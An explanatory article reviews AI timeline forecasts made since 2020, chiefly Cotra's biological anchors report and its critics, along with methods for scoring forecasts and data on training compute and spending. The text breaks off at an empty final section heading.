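# How AI forecasts made since 2020 have fared: training compute, capability trends and economic signals

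## The three kinds of forecast and how to score them

AI forecasters estimate when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability or economic effect. They most often try to date transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Most give a set of probabilities, such as 15% by 2036, rather than a single year. Readers tend to remember the median date, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened.

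In mid-2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model, which is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Its training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic), according to a reader's comment on Ajeya Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). Few commercial products used such models at the time. Two years later Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, was still surprised at how little use companies had made of them, for example as personal assistants that write emails or do simple shopping. There was also little public work on when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra told Daniel Filan in an interview that before her own report, a draft of which she posted in 2020, the views she heard fell into two groups. Some people thought human-level AI could come any day, because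 a computer as powerful as a brain now cost only a few thousand dollars. Others thought current methods would never get there and that human-level AI was about 70 years away.

Forecasters since then have drawn on three sorts of evidence: computation, trends in what models can do, and economic data.

To make a compute-based forecast, the forecaster estimates how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model and when someone could afford them. Cotra's report is the main example. She used the year the computation becomes affordable as a proxy for the year transformative AI arrives, but she told Filan that the true date could be earlier or later. It could be earlier if a collection of specialised models transformed the economy before any single model could, or later if developers had the money but lacked suitable data and training environments.

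Capability forecasts are based on benchmarks, which are sets of problems given to successive models. Forecasters extrapolate the trend in scores or judge when a model will reach a given score. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a later measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The weakness of these forecasts is that the forecaster must still decide which score, if any, would amount to transformative AI.

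Economic forecasters model how fast output would rise if machines took over work that people now do, and they look at interest rates, company revenue and productivity for signs that investors or customers expect this. This evidence is the most direct, because Cotra defines transformative AI by its effect on the economy, which would grow about ten times faster and double every two and a half years instead of every 25. But it comes late, because a new technology shows up in national accounts only after people use it widely.

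Some forecasts combine these kinds. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes regular AI forecasts, used METR's time horizons in its 2026 model to estimate the computation required for an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using it.

### Training compute, algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model, which equals the money spent multiplied by the FLOP each dollar buys. As an invented example, suppose a developer spends $1 million in 2020 at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. The training compute is 10²³ FLOP, and the model answers half the questions on a test correctly. In 2022, better chips give 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar and the developer spends $5 million, so training compute rises tenfold to 10²⁴ FLOP.

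Researchers have also found better methods. With those of 2022, a developer could match the old model's score of half the questions using 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, a quarter of the original compute. Algorithmic efficiency has therefore risen fourfold, and the compute needed for that score has had a halving time of one year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain, so the 2022 run comes to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2020 terms, forty times the 2020 run. Forecasters usually count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because they can add these instead of multiplying the raw factors. The fortyfold increase is 1.6 orders of magnitude: 0.7 from spending, 0.3 from cheaper hardware and 0.6 from better methods.

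Algorithmic efficiency is harder to observe than spending or chip prices because measuring it requires comparing old and new methods at the same level of performance. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in 2020. They found that the FLOP needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold by 2019, which means efficiency doubled about every 16 months. It is a matter of judgement whether a rate from one narrow task holds for more general systems.

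### Checking a forecast before its date comes

Most headline dates for transformative AI are still in the future, which makes the forecasts hard to score. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the same difficulty with forecasts of human extinction, where feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. Evaluators can still do a fair amount before the dates arrive.

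A forecast's inputs are worth checking. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's figures for hardware prices, spending on the largest training run and algorithmic efficiency with forecasts of similar quantities from a 2022 tournament. For prices and spending, it also compares them with estimates of current values by the research organisation Epoch. Putting the tournament's figures into Cotra's model moved its median date by decades, mainly because of different assumptions about how fast hardware would get cheaper and spending would grow. But the tournament had no question on how much compute a transformative model would need, a quantity that nobody can look up and to which Cotra's model is very sensitive. A forecaster may therefore get every observable input right and still miss the date, or come close to it because errors cancel.

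*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later Astral Codex Ten blog post on Cotra's report, judges the report's premises separately from its headline date. The post credits the report with anticipating the AI boom and with premises that held up better than the critics' did, but calls the headline date, around the 2050s, no longer plausible.

Any interim predictions the forecaster made can be checked next, and the useful comparison is with a simple mechanical rule. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute used two such rules to score the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. One rule assumed no change and the other extended the current trend. Both are harder to beat than they sound, because many quantities move slowly and many of the events people ask about are rare. Interim questions also help only if the rival camps answer them differently,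 since an optimist and a pessimist about 2100 who make the same predictions for 2030 will score the same then.

To judge whether Cotra's method added anything, an evaluator also has to compare her forecast with what other people were saying at the time. Her forecast of 2050 looks late in 2026, but in 2020 it fell between Cotra's two clusters.

### The Brier score and the likelihood ratio

The Brier score measures the accuracy of a probability forecast. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds give the formula in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

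If one forecaster gave an event a 10% chance, another gave it 25%, and it happened, the first scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and the second (0.25 − 1)² = 0.56. Both are worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. But one question is little evidence of who forecasts better. If the true chance was 10%, a forecast of 10% would score 0.81 one time in ten and 0.01 the other nine, for an average of 0.09, and any other forecast would average worse.

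That last property is why forecasters use squares. If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f². This is smallest when f equals p, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If the score were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, its expected value would be p + f(1 − 2p). This is a straight line in f, so it is lowest at f = 0 or f = 1. For a sense of scale, Kučinskas and colleagues reported early in 2026 that superforecasters scored 0.086 and the best language models 0.103 on ForecastBench, a comparison of human and machine forecasters, after an adjustment for the difficulty of the questions. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments.

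The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. For the two forecasters above, it is 25/10, or 2.5, in favour of the second. Someone who trusted them equally beforehand should now think it 2.5 times as likely that the second had the better picture, a probability of about 71%. Had the event not happened, the ratio would have been 90/75, or 1.2, in favour of the first. An event that both forecasters thought unlikely shifts the odds much more if it happens than if it doesn't.

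The ratio can also express a change of mind. Cotra's report gave special attention to 2036 because Holden Karnofsky, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, had written in 2016 that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. In 2020 she put the probability of arrival by 2036 at 15%. In August 2022 she raised it to 35% and moved her median from 2050 to 2040. Her odds rose from 0.15/0.85, or 0.176, to 0.35/0.65, or 0.538, which is a ratio of 3.05. This implies that she judged what she had seen and thought through in those two years to be about three times as probable if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it does not. The ratio measures how far she moved, but not whether she was right to. If transformative AI arrives by 2036, the revision will have improved her Brier score on the question from 0.72 to 0.42. If it does not, the revision will have worsened her score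 from 0.02 to 0.12.

### Ways to go wrong

The most familiar mistake in scoring forecasts is hindsight bias. People who know how something turned out tend to overrate how predictable it was. The success of large language models now makes a bet on scale look obvious, but in 2020 plenty of informed people rejected it. Scoring only what forecasters wrote at the time, in their exact words, guards against this bias.

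Selecting forecasters because they turned out right causes a similar problem. If 100 people each guess five coin flips, about three will get all five, and an article about only those three would make them look skilled. Forecasting contests are affected too, though less severely. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported that the organiser of one contest had said luck plays a significant part in who finishes near the very top in a single year.

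Vague predictions are hard to prove wrong, and even careful ones may leave much undefined. Cotra conceded to Filan that her definition of transformative AI lacks concreteness, because it describes effects on growth and not what the system would look like. Definitions also differ between forecasts that use the same term. Cotra's threshold is an economy that doubles every two and a half years, which means growth of about 32% a year. In a survey at the end of the 2022 tournament, the organisers defined transformative AI as a year in which world output exceeds its previous annual peak by more than 15%. Growth of 20% would count as transformative AI for them but not for Cotra. A forecaster may also change her own threshold, and part of Cotra's 2022 revision came from lowering her view of what a system would need to be able to do.

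The last mistake to avoid is counting forecasts that share inputs as independent evidence. Two independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, have a combined ratio of 9. If both rest on the same data, the combined ratio stays near 3. For example, Hadshar's calculation with the tournament's figures keeps Cotra's estimate of the compute required, so any agreement between its dates and Cotra's is partly due to that shared estimate.

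### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A fixed group of forecasters, chosen before anyone knew the outcomes, guards against several of these errors. The best such group for the early 2020s comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among its 169 participants, though the tables of answers on AI risk list 88 superforecasters. The experts worked on AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general.

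The psychologist Philip Tetlock's research team had recruited participants through a public call, *Participate in the hybrid forecasting persuasion tournament*. The team wanted people who had studied existential risks, formally or informally, and could give at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. It offered them $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, and a training module that had improved forecasting accuracy in a randomised trial.

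Participants worked in four stages, first alone and then in teams. They exchanged arguments in writing, and each team summarised its reasoning in a document called a rationale. The organisers offered prizes for good rationales as well as for accuracy, since they also wanted to see whether the two groups could persuade each other. The discussion lasted four months, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

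Questions about years after 2030 would take too long to resolve, so the organisers used a different incentive called reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and they scored higher the closer those predictions were. Some evidence links skill at this with short-range accuracy, but it is unknown whether it also indicates accuracy decades ahead. Superforecasters are few and often discuss questions with one another, so they may predict each other well simply because they know each other's opinions.

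The group has other limits as a benchmark. Superforecasters earned their name mostly on short-range questions about geopolitics and economics. Only 31 or 32 of them answered each of the questions that correspond to Cotra's inputs, and too few AI specialists did so for Hadshar to analyse them separately. One reader of the institute's announcement cited dropout of 19% among superforecasters and 51% among experts, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. Another reader quoted the report's figure that about 42% of the experts, against 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common. A participant who also commented recalled waiting more than a week for replies from a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, by which time the original reasoning had faded from memory.

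## The biological anchors forecast of 2020

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI) model with 2020 methods. She then projected how soon growing budgets, cheaper chips and better methods would make such a training run affordable.

Cotra announced the report in a post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, where she wrote that she had focused on the framework's structure and that the numbers were "very much in flux". In *Forecasting transformative AI*, his summary for lay readers, Holden Karnofsky called the report's forecast the one he found most informative, but he thought its many assumptions made it less reliable.

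### From biology to a training requirement

Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra could not directly measure how much compute it would take. She treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and looked for quantities in biology, called biological anchors, that might be similar to the compute needed to produce it.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. Cotra assumed that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and that a person takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. The product is 10²⁴ FLOP, only about ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra doubted that machines could learn as efficiently as children. GPT-3 had been trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every language-based job. She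 therefore multiplied the estimate by 1,000, to 10²⁷ FLOP.

The evolution anchor counts the computation of every nervous system in our ancestry. The earliest animals with neurons lived roughly 10¹⁶ seconds ago. Cotra assumed an average population of 10²¹ and an average ancestor about as complex as a nematode, a worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second. That makes 10²⁵ FLOP per second across the population and 10⁴¹ FLOP over the whole period.

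For the other four anchors she built a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP a model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person takes in during one second, and for a language model that much data is three or four words. H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, roughly how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. P is the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. K × P^α is the number of training examples, and Cotra estimated K and α from how existing models behaved as they grew.

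Cotra illustrated the formula with a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. She guessed that it would need at least 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, which puts it between a bee's brain and a mouse's. Learning a game takes about an hour, so H is 3,600 seconds. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, training would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. She suggested that this cost was why nobody had trained such a model.

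She set F for a transformative model at about 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain, because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. Neural networks of the time had a fairly stable ratio of computation to parameters, which implied that such a model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, some 1,700 times as many as GPT-3. She ran the formula on ranges for each input, so these central values only roughly reproduce her medians.

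### Effective horizon length

The effective horizon length was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible, and the training compute requirement rises in direct proportion to the horizon length.

Cotra's case for a long horizon starts from the claim that a model able to transform the economy on its own would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. The standard training algorithm is far less efficient. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota trained on 7,000 years of play, while professional players train for a few years. Cotra thought researchers would have to train a model to become a good learner, as natural selection did with animals. This could require a long horizon because it may take months or years to see which of two similar learners is better. In our evolutionary history,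 each such test lasted about a generation.

Developers can also shorten the horizon by rewarding actions that seem likely to help later, as adults do when they praise a child for finishing homework, or by training short steps of reasoning and chaining them together. Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to long ones. A game of Dota lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

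A toy calculation in the report shows how widely the effective horizon length could vary. It assumes that developers spend a fraction q of the training data on the shortest skills, the same fraction of the remainder on skills ten times longer, and so on up to skills that take 32 years. If q is 0.8, the effective horizon length is 15 minutes. If q is 0.2, it is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much compute. There was little evidence for choosing between these estimates, because nobody knew the value of q.

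Cotra therefore split the neural-network hypothesis into three anchors. The short-horizon anchor runs from 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds, with a median of 32 seconds. The medium-horizon anchor goes up to about 1.7 weeks, with a median of nearly nine hours. The long-horizon anchor goes up to 32 years, with a median of about one year.

The genome anchor uses the same formula with a long horizon but replaces the parameter count with the 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes of the human genome. Evolution searched over compact genomes that code for large brains, and the idea is that researchers might do something similar. Cotra was sceptical because, if the genome were the right guide, training a model that learns video games as people do would have cost only a few million dollars, and researchers had tried and failed to build one.

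### Weights

Cotra next ruled out amounts of computation that developers could already afford. If a run the size of AlphaStar's, about 10²³ FLOP, were enough, she reasoned, some company would already have made a fortune from it. She cut the probability of requirements at or below that size to about zero, and cut the probability of larger requirements by progressively less, up to 10²⁷ FLOP. This removed about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's probability and about 30% of the lifetime anchor's, whose median rose to 10²⁸ FLOP.

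| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor | none | 10% |

Cotra wrote that the weights depended on intuitions that differ from person to person. Starting with the largest anchor, she thought it 90% likely that as much computation as evolution used, or less, would be enough. Her reasons were that AlphaStar had learned a hard game with less computation than our ancestors' nervous systems performed in a single second, and that evolution wasted a lot of computation because population sizes were not set to save it. She thought it 80% likely that the long-horizon anchor's amount or less would be enough. She gave the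 medium-horizon anchor the most weight because she expected the shortcuts above to cut the horizon by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but probably not by the 100,000 or more that the short-horizon anchor requires.

In the remaining 10% of cases, where every anchor is too low, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

### A crossing year worked by hand

The requirement falls as algorithms become more efficient, and the affordable computation rises with spending and FLOP per dollar. The model's date for that requirement is the year the affordable computation reaches it.

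Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, when a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, which would grow 3% a year. For comparison, the Manhattan Project took about 0.5% of American GDP at its height, according to Scott Alexander's 2022 review of the report, *Biological Anchors*. Cotra also assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that the computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, more slowly than Hernandez and Brown had measured in image recognition.

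The table below follows the medium-horizon anchor's median requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. It halves the requirement every two and a half years from 2020 and uses a US GDP of $21 trillion for that year.

| Year | Spending on one run | FLOP per dollar | Affordable FLOP | Required FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 7.5 × 10³³ |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 2.0 × 10²⁹ | 4.7 × 10³² |
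| 2040 | $181 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 4.6 × 10³⁰ | 1.2 × 10³² |
| 2044 | $427 billion | 7.8 × 10¹⁹ | 3.3 × 10³¹ | 3.9 × 10³¹ |
| 2045 | $440 billion | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 4.5 × 10³¹ | 2.9 × 10³¹ |

The lines cross in 2045. Spending reaches the GDP limit in about 2043 and grows slowly afterwards. If the requirement halves every three years, the lines cross in 2047, and if it halves every two years, they cross in 2042.

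Cotra's assumed limit on the total gain from better methods matters more. The limit depended on the anchor, as Epoch AI notes in a visual guide to the report. If better methods could reduce the medium-horizon requirement by at most a factor of 100, the crossing would move to 2052.

Without a limit on spending, the same trends give 2035 for the short-horizon median and 2059 for the long-horizon one. A tenfold error in the compute requirement shifts the date by about two and a half years in the 2030s, and by about four years once spending has reached its limit.

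### The model's output and Cotra's own view

The full model repeats this calculation for the whole range of possible requirements. The probability for a given year is the share of the distribution that is affordable by then. Under the table's assumptions, a developer in 2050 could afford the equivalent of about 9 × 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 methods. That exceeds the medians of four anchors with a combined weight of 65%. The model's probability for 2050 is lower than 65%, partly because each anchor is a wide distribution and a good part of the medium-horizon one lies above 9 × 10³⁵ FLOP.

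Epoch AI gives the model's probabilities as about 8% before 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability reaches 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052.

Cotra's personal median was 2050, a round number chosen to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model gave too much probability to early dates, because regulation and other unforeseen obstacles might slow a developer who could afford the computation. She also thought it gave too little to late dates, because over many decades researchers would probably find routes that do not depend on scaling up the methods of 2020. She prepared aggressive and conservative versions of the inputs, with medians of about 2040 and 2090.

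Alexander tested how far the date would move under assumptions different from Cotra's. In *Biological Anchors* he cut the spending limit to 0.1% of GDP, slowed economic growth to 2% a year and hardware progress to a halving every 3.5 years, sped up algorithmic efficiency to a doubling every 1.5 years, and changed the weights. The median moved only to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes did not do much. But the faster algorithmic progress partly offset the changes that delayed the date, so the small shift is weak evidence that the model is robust.

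In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research changed the model's inputs in ways that brought the forecast forward. His median estimate for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, was 2030 or earlier. According to Astral Codex Ten, he also called the model overconfident because Cotra had entered quantities such as the price halving time as single numbers rather than ranges.

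### Does the brain's computation mean anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founding figure in the study of AI risk, attacked the whole approach in a December 2021 essay written as a fictional dialogue. He cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, when he expected computers to match his estimate of the brain's processing power. Computers reached that level in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

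Yudkowsky argued that Moravec was wrong to use the brain's computation to predict when AI would arrive. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Machines use energy so differently from brains that the comparison is worthless, and he saw no reason to expect them to use computation more similarly.

Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique targeted assumptions the report did not make. On the comparison with watts, he said he would take a power-based forecast seriously if AI had systematically improved as its power use grew and had shown insect-like abilities at insect-like power levels. He thought both conditions held for computation. Cotra had made a similar check, estimating that the models of 2020 should be somewhat more capable than bees and much less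 capable than mice, which did not look obviously wrong to her. This test is loose, since nobody has a good way to compare a language model's abilities with an animal's.

Events since then support half of Karnofsky's answer. Larger training runs kept producing better models, as Astral Codex Ten points out. This shows that computation is a sensible thing to measure, but not that the brain is a good guide to how much is enough. A forecaster could have reached the first conclusion from the performance of language models alone.

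In his other main argument, Yudkowsky said he expected AGI to be built with techniques that work differently from those of 2020, so a forecast that steadily halved the computation required would miss their effect. At Cotra's rate, methods had become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Yudkowsky thought it absurd to conclude that the techniques of 2006 could have matched the AI of 2021 if given 50 times the computation.

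Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Cotra on the report, replied by comparing the winner of the 1995 computer chess championship with a modern program. Modern software would have won that tournament with about 50 times less computation, and modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of far more than 1,000. But he added that the comparison is different for the 2015 standard of play, because the old software could not make use of the amount of computation needed to reach it. Carl Shulman, another researcher, argued that new methods tend to appear once there is enough hardware to try them out, so forecasters can still use computation to predict progress that the old methods would never have achieved.

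No new method has replaced large neural networks since 2020. Astral Codex Ten identifies one relevant change, in about 2024, when developers began letting models use much more computation to work through each answer, but considers it too small to overturn the framework. Yudkowsky had argued that AI would arrive before 2050 because either current methods would pay off quickly or people would find better ones. The post cites the rapid progress of current methods in support of that argument.

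He also suspected that the date itself reflected a common bias. According to a half-serious rule known as Platt's law, forecasters always place human-level AI about 30 years ahead. Cotra's model placed it 32 years ahead. The researcher Matthew Barnett checked a set of past forecasts and found a median of 25 years, but he had excluded every prediction later than 2100. The suspicion is hard to test, because an unbiased forecaster could also arrive at 30 years.

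### Moore's law, contradictory anchors and bounds

The blogger nostalgebraist made a more technical complaint. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, he thought the model added little to the assumption that Moore's law, the long-run fall in the price of computation, would continue. If prices fall for long enough, any amount of computation becomes affordable, even the amount evolution used.

In the worked example, a run of AlphaStar's size cost about $1 million in 2020 and used 10²³ FLOP. By 2045 affordable compute, in terms of 2020 methods, has risen by 11.7 orders of magnitude. Spending contributes 5.6 of these, cheaper hardware 3.0 and better methods 3.0, so cheaper hardware supplies only about a quarter of the increase up to the medium-horizon crossing. After about 2043, spending can grow only as fast as GDP, and nearly all further progress has to come from hardware and methods. The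 objection is therefore strongest against the probability that the model assigns to the second half of the century.

Nostalgebraist pointed out in an aside that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic efficiency mainly on one study of image classifiers, and had admitted spending less time on that forecast than on any other part. This proved to be the more important criticism, because efficiency was the input she underestimated most.

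In his comments on the draft, David Roodman objected that the anchors contradict one another. The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by 13 orders of magnitude and rest on opposite ideas of what training resembles, so if one is right, the other is wildly wrong. People usually average estimates because each is a noisy measurement of the same quantity and the errors partly cancel. Cotra's weights instead reflect how likely she thought each theory was, so her mixture is only as good as her list of theories and those weights. If every theory on the list is wrong, the mixture's only correction is the 10% she set aside for higher requirements. She set aside nothing for a requirement that is lower for some reason outside the anchors.

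Karnofsky defended the report on narrower grounds in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific weaknesses that critics had described to him but still found the method useful for setting bounds. The strange anchors make more sense for that purpose. The evolution anchor is then a rough upper limit on the compute that training could require, so its assumptions about nematodes matter less. The anchors also differ by so many orders of magnitude that a bound can hold despite errors that would make a point estimate useless.

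But the early bound is now in doubt. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. If those forecasters are right, the method also failed as a bound.

### The dispute of 2026

Early in 2026, Alexander revisited the report in the Astral Codex Ten post and defended most of it. He attributed the late date mainly to its underestimate of algorithmic efficiency. A later version of the model, by Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson, gives a date of about 2030 when measured growth rates replace the assumed ones.

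He was less sure about the anchors. He thought METR's measurements had ruled out the short-horizon anchor, since models could already do most tasks that take people seconds. He considered the long-horizon anchor unlikely too, since most human projects take less than a year or can be divided into parts that do. That left the medium-horizon anchor, near the middle of Cotra's distribution. He wrote that keeping only that anchor barely changes the model's estimates, because the short and long anchors offset each other. He could not tell whether the method had worked as intended or the result was luck.

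The argument from METR's measurements confuses two quantities. METR measures how long a task a finished model can complete, while Cotra's effective horizon length is how long a model must act during training to complete one example. Under the short-horizon anchor, we would expect a model trained mostly on short examples to be able to complete tasks of several hours. The evidence would count against that anchor only if developers passed the equivalent of about 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 methods and still had nothing transformative.

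A critic replied in February 2026 that Alexander had excused the wrong part of the forecast. Anyone can extend the trends in spending and chip prices. The hard part is estimating how much computation transformative AI needs, and the critic argued that Cotra's figure for this was a bad guess. Multiplying several rough guesses can give a good estimate. If five factors are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, the product is typically wrong by less than a factor of five. But each guess has to be roughly right, and a single guess with no connection to reality spoils the answer. The critic took the nematode calculation as a sign that Cotra's reasoning had lost that connection. Two absurd extremes that happen to cancel do not make the middle estimates trustworthy, because the same process produced all of them.

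That is a fair point about method, but it does not show that the requirement was wrong. Nobody can check the requirement yet, and the errors in the growth rates are large enough to explain the late date on their own. If the requirement is also too high, correcting only the growth rates would still give a date that is too late.

Some forecasters have kept Cotra's framework and replaced the anchors. One commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines* compared it to climate models and said that all discussion of AI dates should start from it, but thought the distribution of compute requirements should be substantially lower. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* keeps investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress but derives a bound on the compute requirement from scaling laws, which relate training compute to a model's measured performance. This avoids relying on estimates about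 nematodes, though the forecaster must still decide what measured performance would count as transformative.

The anchors are becoming testable. Astral Codex Ten puts the growth of effective compute at 10.7 times a year. If that rate has held since GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, the largest training runs of 2026 are equivalent to about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is about 50 times the lifetime anchor's median, yet the world economy is growing by far less than 30% a year. This counts against the lifetime anchor, which Cotra already thought unlikely. At the same rate of compute growth, developers would pass the short-horizon median in about 2027 and the medium-horizon median in about 2031.

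## Training compute and spending since 2020 against the projections

Outsiders can already check two of Cotra's inputs, the cost of the largest training run and FLOP per dollar. Between 2020 and 2022, three groups projected these quantities, and their figures for the mid-2020s differ by a factor of ten or more.

### Three projections

For 2025, Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion, with $300 million as her conservative figure, and that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, up from 10¹⁷ in 2020. She reasoned that Google and its rivals could already afford this, and thought there was enough excitement about AI that several of them would spend a few hundred million dollars on experiments that earned little. For later years, she noted that such companies held $50–100 billion in cash, were worth close to $1 trillion and could perhaps borrow half their value. She guessed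 that a whole project would cost two to ten times as much as the compute for its final run, and arrived at a run of about $100 billion in 2040.

According to Hadshar, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected the largest training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024 and about $300 million in 2050, which implies that spending would double every 8.4 years. Many of them started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier. They wrote that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that large companies were cutting budgets, and that a lack of data would limit language models before a lack of money did. They also expected the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years. With these figures, Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090, and slower growth in spending causes more of the delay than any other input.

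In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked how long the previous decade's growth in training compute could last. OpenAI had found in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. Lohn and Musser extended this trend at the prices of the time, when a dollar bought about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP on Google's chips at full speed. On this projection, the largest run would cost over $450 million at the end of 2021, as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) by May 2023, and more than US GDP by June 2026.

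Cheaper computation would make little difference at that growth rate. If FLOP per dollar doubled every four years, the run would cost more than US GDP by November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, by May 2027. Chips would run out sooner. By December 2025 a single run would occupy every accelerator (a chip specialised for this kind of arithmetic) in every data centre for three years. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it had not already. They expected AI progress to rely more on better algorithms and on adapting models to particular uses.

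### What the largest runs used and cost

Developers now rarely publish their training compute, so most figures for recent models are outside estimates. The table uses Lohn and Musser's estimates for GPT-3 and Epoch AI's for later models. The GPT-4 row is a rough inference based on OpenAI's habit of using about 100 times more compute for each new generation and on a chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* that shows the record cost rising about tenfold since GPT-4.

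| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | $1.7–4.6 million |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 1–3 × 10²⁵ | about $50 million |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | no public figure | a little under $500 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | about $500 million |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | less than GPT-4.5 | no public figure |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | more than GPT-4.5 | no public figure |

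Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The trend among the five largest models has risen about 10,000-fold. Training compute rose about 1,700-fold in the five years between GPT-3 and Grok 4, or 4.4 times a year.

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. It used amortised cost, which counts only the share of the chips' working life that a training run uses up. Epoch AI's later estimate is a factor of 3.5 a year. The increase from $4.6 million for GPT-3 to $500 million for Grok 4 is a factor of about 2.5 a year, but this compares a cloud rental price with an amortised cost.

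When a developer disclosed too little about a model, Epoch AI sometimes estimated its training compute from its benchmark scores. This further weakens those estimates as evidence, because they assume that more compute produces better scores and so cannot be used to test that assumption.

### How the three projections fared

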